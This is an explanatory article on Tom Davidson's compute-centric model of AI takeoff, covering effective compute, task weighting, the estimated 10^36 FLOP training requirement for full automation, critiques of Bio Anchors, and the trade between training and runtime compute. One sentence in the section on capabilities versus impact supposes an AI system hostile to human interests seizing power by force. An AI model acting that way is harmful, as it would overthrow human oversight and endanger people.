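# Forecasting AI automation from training compute: the requirement for full automation and the gap from 20 percent

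## Effective compute and the share of cognitive tasks AI can do

Compute-based forecasting uses the amount of computation that goes into training artificial intelligence (AI) to predict when it will be able to do people's work. Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. A forecaster estimates how many FLOP a developer would need to train AI with a given ability, then estimates when someone will be able to pay for that many. Researchers keep finding algorithms that achieve more with each FLOP, so forecasters use effective compute, the number of FLOP that would have been needed to get the same result with 2020 algorithms.

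In June 2023, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report by its analyst Tom Davidson. Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He treats this time as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks and the amount needed for AI that can do 20 percent of them. Davidson's best guess for this ratio is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs, each a factor of ten). The speed is how fast effective compute in the largest training run grows.

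To estimate the speed of takeoff, Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), a simulation of AI investment, research and economic growth. The research institute Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the experiments, and in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* it presented a website where visitors can enter their own values for each parameter. In 2023, the median simulation gave a takeoff of about three years. Davidson wanted the figure because a short takeoff leaves governments and developers little time to respond to early evidence of danger and makes it more likely that one of them pulls far ahead of the rest.

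### Effective compute

Three factors determine the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Software here means only algorithmic efficiency, measured as the number of 2020 FLOP that one present FLOP is worth. In Davidson's example, one FLOP used with 2025 algorithms might do the work of ten used with 2020 algorithms. FLOP per dollar measures the quality and price of chips.

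Suppose a developer spends $10 million on a training run in 2020, and each dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP. The run uses 10²⁴ FLOP. The software multiplier is 1 in the base year, so effective compute is also 10²⁴ FLOP. Some years later the developer spends $20 million, chips deliver twice as many FLOP per dollar, and better algorithms need half as many FLOP for the same result. The new run uses 4 × 10²⁴ physical FLOP, or 8 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP. Effective compute grew eightfold because spending, FLOP per dollar and software efficiency each doubled.

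The doublings add up because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the same rule gives the speed:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars)

where g is the growth rate. The rule is exact for continuously compounded rates, which are the ones Davidson uses throughout. In the full *Takeoff speeds report* he works through a case in which spending grows at 30 percent a year and chips and software at 40 percent each. The total is 110 percent, and growth at that rate for one year multiplies effective compute by e^1.1, which is almost exactly 3. Ordinary year-on-year percentages would mislead here. Over a year the three factors rise by 35, 49 and 49 percent, which sum to 133, while their product rises by 200. At 110 percent a year effective compute gains roughly half an OOM annually, so a gap of six OOMs, a millionfold increase, takes about 13 years.

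Growth since then has been faster than those illustrative rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that physical training compute grows 4.5 times a year and effective training compute about 10 times, or one OOM a year. *Takeoff speeds update*, a forum post that updates Davidson's inputs with Epoch's later figures, estimates about 12 times a year, compared with about 2.5 times in the original interactive model. The physical part of such estimates is based on counts of chips and running time. The software part is less certain, because someone has to judge how many FLOP the old algorithms would have needed to match a new system.

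Davidson's framework mainly assumes that some quantity of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train AI that does all cognitive work with 2020 algorithms, provided that the experts of 2020 had two to five years to experiment with it. It treats later discoveries only as reductions in that quantity. The equation cannot properly represent an algorithm that enables an ability 2020 methods could not reach at any scale, so the forecaster would have to enter it as a very large multiplier. The equation also omits data and training environments. Davidson lists both points among the framework's limitations.

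### Cognitive tasks and their weights

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a workflow that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. This includes nearly all office work and much manual work. In his example, a plumber's cognitive tasks include taking in the sights and sounds of the problem, choosing a plan and deciding second by second what to do next, and exclude only the physical execution.

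The tasks are small ones. Giving medical advice or proofreading a document breaks down into subtasks, which break down further, and Davidson means the lowest level, so that he need not deal with tasks that AI can half do. He then weights each task by what people earned while doing it in 2020:

weight of task T = Σᵢ (dollars person i earned doing T) ÷ Σᵢ (dollars person i earned)

Suppose an economy consists of a lawyer who earns $75 an hour and a plumber who earns $25 an hour. Each works 40 hours a week, of which the lawyer spends 12 on email and the plumber 4. Together they earn $4,000 a week, including $1,000 for time spent on email, so email has a weight of 25 percent, although it takes up only 20 percent of their hours. AI that could do all the email in this economy and nothing else would score 25 percent on Davidson's scale.

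The weights stay at their 2020 values however the economy changes. Email keeps its 25 percent even after automation has made it nearly free, and work that first appears in 2026 has no weight. With fixed weights, the share changes only when AI's abilities change, but it reflects the current economy less well over time. Davidson acknowledges that the economy has no fixed list of tasks and that the share AI can do would be hard to measure.

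### Performing a task and automating it

In Davidson's usage, AI can *readily perform* a task if organisations could complete the necessary engineering and workflow changes within a year of making them a priority, and would profit from doing so. A model that could assess insurance claims only after the insurer had spent three years rebuilding its records would not qualify. The definition does not consider the cost of running the AI. Davidson expected AI to undercut people as soon as it could do their tasks, because renting enough compute to match a standard estimate of the brain's computation then cost about $10 an hour. But he acknowledged that the first systems able to do a valuable task might be expensive to run. In that case, the date when automation becomes profitable would be more meaningful than the date when AI can readily perform the task.

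To *readily automate* a task, AI must be able to perform it, and there must be enough computing capacity to run copies in place of everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones a day. This capacity is called runtime compute, which is used to run trained models rather than to train them. If AI could perform half of all cognitive tasks but there was only enough hardware to run one copy, it would not have automated half of them. Earlier automation can also increase the number of copies needed for other tasks. If people freed from email all move into programming, it takes more copies to replace the programmers.

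Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI system or collection of systems that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks. A set of specialised systems would count even if none of them could do as wide a range of tasks as one person, and Davidson thinks his framework fits such a set more naturally than a single general system. In addition to AGI, full automation requires enough copies of these systems to do the work.

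Davidson defines takeoff duration as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, instead measured takeoff from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A recent survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes Davidson's takeoff in much the same terms as Bostrom's, but Davidson treats the period after AGI separately and guesses that it would last less than a year unless people chose to slow down. Astral Codex Ten's blog review, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, words the milestones as shares of human jobs, which changes their meaning because AI could reach 20 percent on Davidson's scale by being able to do a fifth of every job but no job in full.

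Davidson describes the 20 percent starting point as fairly arbitrary. At 5 percent, a single success such as self-driving vehicles could mark the start of takeoff while AI remained weak at everything else. A 50 percent threshold would be too late, since AI might already be transforming the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to workers, so AI that did 20 percent of their work could add about $10 trillion a year. This estimate is a little high because many tasks have a physical component, but it may be too low because AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced. A different starting point would give a different duration from the same simulation, so the full report also measures takeoff in other ways, such as the time between AI doubling what people could achieve by thinking alone and AI multiplying it by ten.

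### Capabilities and economic impact

Each of these milestones concerns what AI could do if organisations used it wherever that was profitable. Davidson calls their pace the takeoff of capabilities. He distinguishes it from the takeoff of impact, the time AI takes to go from having a significant effect on the world to having one comparable to the industrial revolution. He measures the takeoff of impact by the number of years between gross domestic product (GDP) growing at 5 percent a year and at 20 percent a year. He also discusses a measure from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year.

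AI capabilities and their economic impact can take off at different speeds, and either can be faster. If regulation and safety concerns hold back deployment and ease only gradually over decades, capabilities could advance quickly while the economy changes slowly. Impact takes off faster than capabilities if deployment delays shrink as AI improves, because more capable systems then reach users sooner than weaker ones did. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation blocks nearly all economic use until a system hostile to human interests takes power by force, and the impact comes all at once. GDP can also stall for physical reasons, since no amount of cognitive labour can replace the materials needed to build a house.

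Davidson considers impact probably more important than capabilities but harder to forecast, because a forecast of impact needs everything a forecast of capabilities does, plus assumptions about regulation, equipment and the effort of fitting AI into firms. He acknowledges that the capability measures may turn out to be "made-up concepts derived from a growth model". Statisticians can record an extra $10 trillion of output, but they have no data series for what firms could automate within a year if they tried, so anyone placing existing AI on the capability scale has to estimate its position indirectly.

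### From Bio Anchors to the Full Takeoff Model

Much of this framework comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy known as Bio Anchors. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such AI with 2020 algorithms, using the human brain and its evolution as points of comparison. She then projected when a developer could afford that many, based on three trends that Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* sets out: better algorithms, cheaper computation and a growing willingness to spend. Davidson kept the unit (FLOP with 2020 algorithms), the three factors and, with small adjustments, her estimates of the training requirement. He added a second, lower requirement for AI that can do 20 percent of tasks. Cotra had already guessed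 that networks trained on short tasks could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 percent of economically valuable labour, but her model, unlike Davidson's, gave such systems no part in speeding up later progress. He also replaced her fixed trends for chips and algorithms with equations in which progress depends on research spending. On Cotra's trends, with each factor growing at about 28 percent a year, a gap of four OOMs takes about 11 years to cross.

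*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical account on Epoch's website, names a growth model of automation by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones as one source for the economic side. The Full Takeoff Model is built around three production functions, formulas that turn inputs into output, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), a number that governs how far abundance in one task makes up for scarcity in another. The simulation moves forward in short time steps, each of which runs as follows.

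1. Multiply software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Convert that figure into the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. With Davidson's best-guess settings, 10³² effective FLOP corresponds to 20 percent and 10³⁶ to all of them.
3. Compare the runtime compute available with the number of copies needed to replace the people doing those tasks. This gives the share AI could automate.
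4. Feed workers, machines and AI copies into the three production functions to get the step's output of goods and services and its quantity of research. In software research, computing power for experiments takes the place of machines.
5. Raise software and FLOP per dollar according to the research done, and raise spending on the next run in line with economic growth and investors' appetite. That appetite jumps at what Davidson calls wake-up, when investors see what AI could earn; he places it at the point where AI could automate about 6 percent of tasks.
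6. Return to the first step with the new values. The larger run lets AI take on more tasks, including tasks in research, so the next round of improvements comes sooner.

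## How much training compute full automation would take

In the Full Takeoff Model, AI can perform every cognitive task once training uses 10³⁶ effective FLOP. This is Davidson's median estimate of the training requirement for AGI, and he considers the true figure highly uncertain. Of the parameters he varied in 2023, the training requirement had the greatest effect on the length of takeoff.

### What the number refers to

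The requirement describes a hypothetical training run that experts design using the ideas of 2020 and a few years of experiments. No developer could have carried out a run of 10³⁶ FLOP. It is about 300 billion times the size of the run behind PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, which was the largest that Davidson knew of when he wrote the *Takeoff speeds report*. Drew Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated for him that all the discrete graphics processors in the world, running without pause, could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. At that rate, the run would have taken 50 million years. Davidson thinks Lohn's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the run would still have taken millions of years.

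Better algorithms reduce the physical compute needed for training, so the forecast does not require so long a wait. If algorithms become 10,000 times as efficient as those of 2020, AGI takes 10³² physical FLOP, and if they become a million times as efficient, it takes 10³⁰.

Some advances are hard to classify as 2020 algorithms or later progress. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published rules for dividing a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that these rules gave too little to data and that model size and data should grow at the same rate, a finding known as Chinchilla scaling. The 2020 rules were wrong partly because Kaplan's group used small models. Experts with an enormous amount of compute for experiments would probably have noticed the mistake within a few years, so the better rule arguably belongs with the 2020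 algorithms. But most people would also list it as progress made since 2020, and a forecaster who counts it both ways will expect AGI too early. The error is limited in this case because Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that the better rule reduces the compute needed by less than a factor of ten over much of the range that developers use.

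### Where the estimate comes from

Cotra's distribution in Bio Anchors, which Davidson adjusted, is a weighted mixture of several estimates, each of which starts from a biological quantity.

The *lifetime* anchor is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. A standard estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which over 30 years is about 10²⁴ FLOP. PaLM's training run exceeded this total without producing AGI, so the anchor makes sense only if it is adjusted well upward to account for 2020 algorithms learning less efficiently than people do.

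The *evolution* anchor, by far the largest, is the computation performed by all the animal brains in the evolutionary history that led to humans. It represents the case in which developers understand so little about intelligence that they have to repeat the whole evolutionary search.

The *neural network* anchors estimate the compute needed to train a network that runs on about as much computation as the brain. The estimate depends heavily on what Cotra calls the horizon length, roughly how long the model has to work on each training example before anyone can tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback at once, while running a business might take months to do so. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a ten-second example takes 10¹⁶ FLOP and a month-long example takes about 2.6 × 10²¹, so the longer horizon raises the requirement by more than five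 OOMs for the same number of examples.

Cotra's weighted mixture had a median of about 10³⁵ FLOP for transformative AI. She had reduced the probability of low values because AI in 2020 did not seem close to being transformative. Davidson raised the whole distribution by one order of magnitude for AGI, because AI could transform the economy before it could do every cognitive task. This brought the median to 10³⁶ FLOP. The size of the increase is his judgement about how much harder AGI is, and he does not derive it from data. He also lowered, from 10 percent to 4 percent, the probability that AGI needs more compute than evolution used.

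Davidson's distribution is very wide. When he compared his model's dates with Cotra's, he used requirements of 10³³, 10³⁶ and 10³⁹, the highest a million times the lowest. Because some people thought his median was too high, he also ran the simulations with a median of about 10³¹, which made the median date of full automation about ten years earlier.

Cotra's anchors are also for a single system that can do everything. Several specialised systems might do the same work with smaller training runs. But a shortage of something other than compute, such as data, could prevent AGI even once enough compute was available.

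### Whether any amount of compute would have been enough

Evolution is the main reason to believe that enough compute would have made up for everything researchers did not know in 2020. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding of it, so a search on the same scale should be enough to produce AGI. Davidson gives a 4 percent chance that AGI needs more compute than that. One weakness in this argument is that the evolution anchor, as the blog Astral Codex Ten describes it, counts only the calculations in animals' brains. A developer repeating the search would also have to simulate an environment rich enough to reward intelligence.

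Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a different objection to Bio Anchors. He expected someone to discover a new paradigm whose effect could not be expressed as a multiplier on compute, much as aeroplanes went from impossible to build in 1900 to possible by 1920. He also thought that if deep learning would not produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. On this view, 10³⁶ FLOP could be the correct requirement for 2020 methods and still not help predict when AGI will arrive.

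Davidson gives about a 6 percent chance of a substantial discontinuity around the human level, meaning a single advance worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Progress so far appears to have been gradual. In early 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the evidence in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning and that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its training compute, had mostly held. He also thought that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AGI well before 2050, because deep learning was succeeding sooner than Cotra had forecast.

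### Whether better algorithms only lower the requirement

The model uses the same software multiplier for every task and every size of training run. A reviewer whom Davidson invited to comment on a draft disputed this assumption in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The review is unsigned, but the reviewer is probably David Schneider-Joseph. The review recommends picturing AI progress as a tide rising over a landscape of tasks, and the published report thanks him for that suggestion.

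One of his examples is chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. He saw it as a change in the kind of thinking a model does, like a person moving from snap judgement to deliberate reasoning. Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how many fewer FLOP a new method needs to match an old result, and he argued that this measure cannot capture such a change. He said he would not be shocked if a trick of this kind led to AGI within a few years.

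His other argument is mathematical. Experiments on speech recognition by Droppo and Elibol (2021) compared transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older type. Both followed scaling laws in which the error falls towards the same floor as training compute C rises, but at different rates:

LSTM error = 0.307 + a × C^(−0.167)

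transformer error = 0.307 + b × C^(−0.197)

Here a and b are constants. The two curves cross at C₀, about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and above that point the transformer has the lower error. Setting the errors equal gives the compute that an LSTM needs to match a transformer:

C(LSTM) ÷ C₀ = (C(transformer) ÷ C₀)^1.18

The exponent 1.18 is 0.197 divided by 0.167. Because it is greater than 1, the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. An LSTM needs about 10 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 1,400 times as much to match one trained with 10³⁶. Someone who assumed the advantage at 10²⁴ FLOP was constant would underestimate it at 10³⁶ by a factor of about 150, which is (10¹²)^0.18.

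The reviewer suggested that breakthroughs of this size might come every five to ten years. Three of them before AGI would make the underestimate a factor of 150 × 150 × 150, or about 3.4 million. He proposed that effective compute behaves more like hardware raised to the power of software than like hardware multiplied by software.

His factor needs correcting before it can be applied to Davidson's estimate, because he treats 10³⁶ as the compute used with the new algorithm, while Davidson counts FLOP with the old one. If the run is worth 10³⁶ FLOP with the old algorithm, the same exponents give an underestimate by a factor of about 70. The transformer also dates from 2017, so 2020 algorithms already include its gains. The calculation shows what another architecture with a steeper scaling law could contribute, but it extrapolates across 12 orders of magnitude from speech experiments.

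Gundlach and colleagues have since tested the idea on language models. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from a small transformer, such as its activation function or its method of normalisation, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements over an LSTM that they combined, including the switch to a transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

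They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loose accuracy target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one, which is consistent with the reviewer's claim that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But the changes researchers had made to the transformer since 2017 had almost no effect on its scaling exponent, and neither did the choice between two common optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training.

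Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling a further 3.7, together 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. These figures depend on the scaling laws holding far outside the range of the experiments, because the models tested had at most 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reached a similar conclusion about the transformer, putting the gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale.

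These results support the reviewer's view of the transformer but give less support to his expectation of repeated breakthroughs. Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations from an 11-year period, and only one changed the scaling exponent. One such change in 11 years is a little slower than the slowest rate the reviewer suggested, although they did not test every innovation from the period.

The same work raises a problem for any scale defined by one year's algorithms. If an algorithm's advantage depends on the size of the run, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that progress can look exponential compared with one older algorithm and be zero compared with another. Most of the gains they could explain come from replacing LSTMs, and a 2020 baseline already includes that change. Software progress since 2020, measured in 2020 FLOP, may therefore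 be slower than a trend starting in 2012 suggests. If a new architecture with a better scaling exponent appears, progress will be faster at the frontier than measurements on small models show.

### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Cotra's anchors assume that the amount of computation in a brain is a guide to how much a machine needs. The reviewer distrusted such estimates. He thought artificial networks might match the brain with 1 percent as many connections as its cortex has, because they have less noise, run faster in series and learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. AI systems at the time he wrote would then have been within one order of magnitude of the necessary size. Under a rule Davidson uses elsewhere, training compute grows with the square of a model's size, so a network one hundredth as large would need 10,000 times less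 of it. This would lower a requirement of 10³⁶ to about 10³².

Schneider-Joseph made a more specific criticism in 2026, in a comment that Alexander shared in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that 2020 algorithms were about 2.5 OOMs less efficient than the brain, give or take one OOM. She based this partly on how other human inventions compare with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and that the same method would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040. If he is right, nothing ties the requirement to 2020 in particular. Choosing the wrong reference year could then shift the requirement by several OOMs, because algorithms improve by four OOMs in 11 years on the estimate that Gundlach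 and colleagues started from.

Alexander is more sympathetic to the anchors. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that the very high and very low ones roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the forecast. He also judges Cotra's horizon lengths against estimates by the research organisation METR of how long a task AI can complete. AI systems could already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and in early 2026 they were approaching tasks that take a day, so he concludes that the anchor based on seconds is ruled out. This inference is weak because METR measures the length of the tasks that a trained model can finish, while Cotra's horizon length concerns how much computation each training example needs. A model trained mostly on next-word prediction, with immediate feedback, might still learn to do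 work that takes hours.

### Data and training environments

Davidson's model leaves out data and training environments, the simulated settings in which AI practises tasks and receives feedback. He thinks takeoff would be slower than he estimates if good data took a long time to collect, and faster if developers could increase the supply quickly. He suggests that a fuller model would have a combined gap in compute and data, which developers could cross with more of either. Some of his reasoning about compute would carry over, since investment and automation would also increase the supply of data. But the amount of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years, so he could not extrapolate a comparable trend.

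The omission has become more important since 2023. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, and other developers soon released their own. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This requires suitable problems and a reliable way to check the answers, and more compute alone provides neither.

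Training data and environments are easier to get for some kinds of work than for others. The reviewer noted in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that a computer can sometimes check automatically whether code is correct, which gives AI an almost unlimited supply of training problems in programming. There is no such test for whether a manager handled a dispute well or a lawyer chose the right strategy. Full automation includes these tasks, so leaving out data and environments probably distorts the estimated compute requirement for automating all cognitive tasks more than the estimate for 20 percent of them.

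The training compute of reasoning models is also hard to express in 2020 FLOP. The estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient covers only pre-training, so it omits any gains from reinforcement learning. No one can afford to test how large a training run with 2020 methods would have to be to match a modern reasoning model.

Alexander thinks reasoning models visibly bent the trend in AI's abilities but doubts that the bend was large enough to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. Davidson's figures suggest a larger effect. He estimated that letting AI think for longer could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and possibly more.

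### What the evidence since 2025 says about the estimate

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander concludes that Cotra's estimate of the requirement held up reasonably well and that her main error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She had assumed growth of about 30 percent a year, and Epoch's later figures put it at about 200 percent. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown (2020), which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers could not optimise for that goal directly. Alexander says that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task. This follows from the reviewer's argument, since hard tasks need larger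 runs and the advantage of a better algorithm grows with the size of the run.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes Alexander's verdict on the requirement. It argues that estimating the compute needed for AGI is the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. According to the reply, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has praised her model, but his main improvement was to replace the biological anchors with his own estimates of the requirement.

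The evidence cannot settle this disagreement yet, and even the arrival of AGI might not. Suppose a developer eventually trains AGI with 10²⁹ physical FLOP. A forecaster who thinks algorithms have become 100 times as efficient since 2020 will conclude that the requirement was 10³¹ FLOP, while one who thinks they have become ten million times as efficient will conclude that it was 10³⁶. Both would have predicted the same physical run, because the date of AGI depends on the requirement divided by software efficiency, and an error in one can cancel an error in the other.

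## Running many copies and letting models think longer

Training a model takes compute only once, but each running copy needs compute for as long as it works. Davidson's definition of automation takes both into account, because AI can readily automate a task only when there is enough hardware to replace everyone doing it. His best guess is that an AGI would need 10¹⁶ effective FLOP per second to run, ten times the standard estimate for a human brain. He measures this, like training, in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so better software reduces the hardware each copy needs.

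### How many copies the training hardware could run

Davidson estimates that developers will be able to run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time they train the first one. That is more than 1,000 for every person alive. He mentions "some other assumptions" behind the figure, and a simple calculation reproduces it. Suppose the training run of 10³⁶ FLOP lasts 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months. The hardware must then deliver 10²⁹ FLOP per second, and once training ends the developer can use all of it to run copies:

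copies = training compute ÷ (length of run × FLOP per second per copy)

10³⁶ ÷ (10⁷ × 10¹⁶) = 10¹³, or 10 trillion

If the run took a year, it would need only about a third of the hardware, which could then run about 3 trillion copies. If the developer also used chips from outside the training run, it could run more.

Training takes so much more compute than running a model partly because of Cotra's horizon length. Longer training examples require more compute, but they do not make the finished model larger or increase the compute needed to run it. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report for Epoch AI, gives a rule of thumb for existing language models: producing one token, which is a word or part of a word, takes roughly the square root of the training compute. A model trained with 10³⁶ FLOP would therefore need about 10¹⁸ FLOP per token.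 If a copy had to write ten tokens a second to keep up with a person, the training hardware could run about 10 billion copies, more than the number of people in the world, though this extrapolates the rule far beyond the models it describes.

Davidson gives lower numbers in a footnote to the full *Takeoff speeds report*. According to the footnote, developers are "not too far off" being able to run 1 billion AGIs when they train the first one, and can typically run 10 billion within two years. These numbers are hard to reconcile with 10 trillion. The footnote may be describing simulations in general, including those in which AGI takes much less than 10³⁶ FLOP to train.

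### Why runtime compute rarely limits automation

In Davidson's simulations with the Full Takeoff Model, there was nearly always enough runtime compute to replace the people doing each task that AI could perform. By the time developers have enough hardware to train a model that can do a task, they can usually run far more copies than there are workers to replace. Whether the milestones refer to tasks AI could perform or tasks it could automate makes less than a year's difference to takeoff, according to a footnote in the summary on Open Philanthropy's website.

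Research needs relatively few copies. Davidson estimates that tens of thousands of people work on software for the most advanced AI. His model assumes that 16 million people work on hardware research, which he considers 10 to 100 times too many. He left the error in because it hardly affects the results.

Runtime compute matters more if AGI is easy to train, because the developer then needs less hardware for the training run. With a requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, the same calculation gives 100 million copies, and with 10²⁸ it gives 100,000. Davidson tentatively estimates that a shortage of runtime compute would delay automating hardware research only if the requirement were below about 10³¹ FLOP. Below 10²⁸, he thinks there might be too few AGIs to speed up research much. Replacing workers across the whole economy takes billions of copies, so the shortage would begin at a higher requirement, around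 3 × 10³² FLOP for 3 billion copies. These thresholds are probably too high, because an AGI that took less compute to train would probably also be smaller and need less than 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run. Even so, forecasters who think Davidson's training requirement is too high have more reason than he does to worry about runtime compute.

The cost of each copy also matters. Davidson estimated that renting enough compute to match a brain cost about $10 an hour, assuming that this took 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a chip delivering 10¹⁴ rented for about $1 an hour. At the same price, an AGI running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms would cost $100 an hour. Better chips and algorithms would reduce this. But Davidson notes that demand for chips could push prices back up once AI was adding trillions of dollars to the economy, and the supply of chips would then limit how many AIs people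 could run.

Villalobos and Atkinson point out that running a model over its lifetime often takes far more compute than training it, because so many people use the same model. This is consistent with Davidson's finding, which is about whether there is enough hardware to replace workers, not whether running models takes less total compute than training them.

### Trading training compute for thinking time

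If developers have far more runtime compute than they need, they can spend some of it on better answers. A model often does better when it produces many answers to a problem, evaluates them and submits the best. If each attempt has a probability p of being correct, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

provided that the attempts are independent. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of finding a correct answer in 100 attempts. To benefit, it also needs a reliable way to recognise the correct answer.

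Davidson's main example is a result from OpenAI. When a model generated 100 solutions to each maths problem and then chose the best, its performance improved as much as if the model had been 30 times larger. A model one thirtieth the size needs about one thirtieth of the compute per attempt, so 100 attempts use about 3.3 times as much compute as one answer from the larger model, plus the compute needed to evaluate them. But the larger model takes 900 times as much compute to train if training compute grows with the square of model size, as Davidson assumes elsewhere, or 30 times as much if both models learn from the same amount of data.

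Davidson applies the same idea to AGI. Suppose a developer has completed a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP, 100 times less than AGI requires, and has enough hardware to run 100 billion AGIs. The developer gives the model 100 times as much computation for each problem as an AGI would use. If the extra thinking makes up for the smaller training run, the hardware produces as much as 1 billion AGIs would. Working 168 hours a week, 1 billion AGIs would put in as many hours as about 4 billion people working 40-hour weeks, which is roughly the size of the world's workforce.

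Davidson thinks this trade could reduce the training compute needed by one to three OOMs, and including it in the Full Takeoff Model brought the best-guess date forward by about five years. This is roughly as expected, because in his simpler calculation, which leaves out AI automation, effective compute grows by an average of half an OOM a year, or 2.5 OOMs in five years. If effective compute now grows by about one OOM a year, as later estimates suggest, the same reduction would bring full automation forward by only one to three years.

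### How far the trade goes

The trade was switched off in the version of the model that Davidson's reviewer saw. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer urged him to turn it on because it had a large effect on the results and developers were very likely to use it. Davidson had written that experiments supported the trade for at least a few OOMs, and that the theoretical argument seemed to let it continue almost indefinitely. The reviewer thought theory also implied a limit, because the trade ran out after about three OOMs in a mathematical model he had analysed.

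A month after Davidson's report, Villalobos and Atkinson published estimates based on experiments with several techniques. In one experiment, they trained AI agents of different sizes to play the board game Hex and varied how many positions the agents searched before each move. For weak agents, a little more than 1.6 OOMs of extra search could replace one OOM of training. For strong agents, only about 1.1 OOMs of extra search could replace 1.6 OOMs of training. As the agents approached perfect play, neither could replace the other, because the agents needed a minimum amount of both.

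The savings from repeated sampling depend mainly on how easily answers can be checked. Where checking was hard, Villalobos and Atkinson thought developers could save at most one OOM of training compute by using about 1.5 OOMs more runtime compute. Where it was easy, they thought developers could save three OOMs by using six more. Combining techniques saved less than the separate savings would suggest, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. Villalobos and Atkinson generally expected combinations to save at most two to three OOMs, which is close to the reviewer's limit.

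The table shows their overall estimates for three kinds of task. The last column applies these rates to Davidson's example, assuming that AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run, and that the developer uses only the hardware from the smaller training run.

| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra runtime compute per answer | Equivalent number of AGIs |
|---|---|---|---|
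| Most language tasks that do not depend on specific facts or narrow skills | 1 OOM | 1 to 2 OOMs | 10 billion to 100 billion |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | 2 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs | 100 million to 1 billion |
| Tasks where answers are cheap to check and many attempts can run in parallel | 3 to 4 OOMs | 5 to 6 OOMs | 1,000 to 100,000 |

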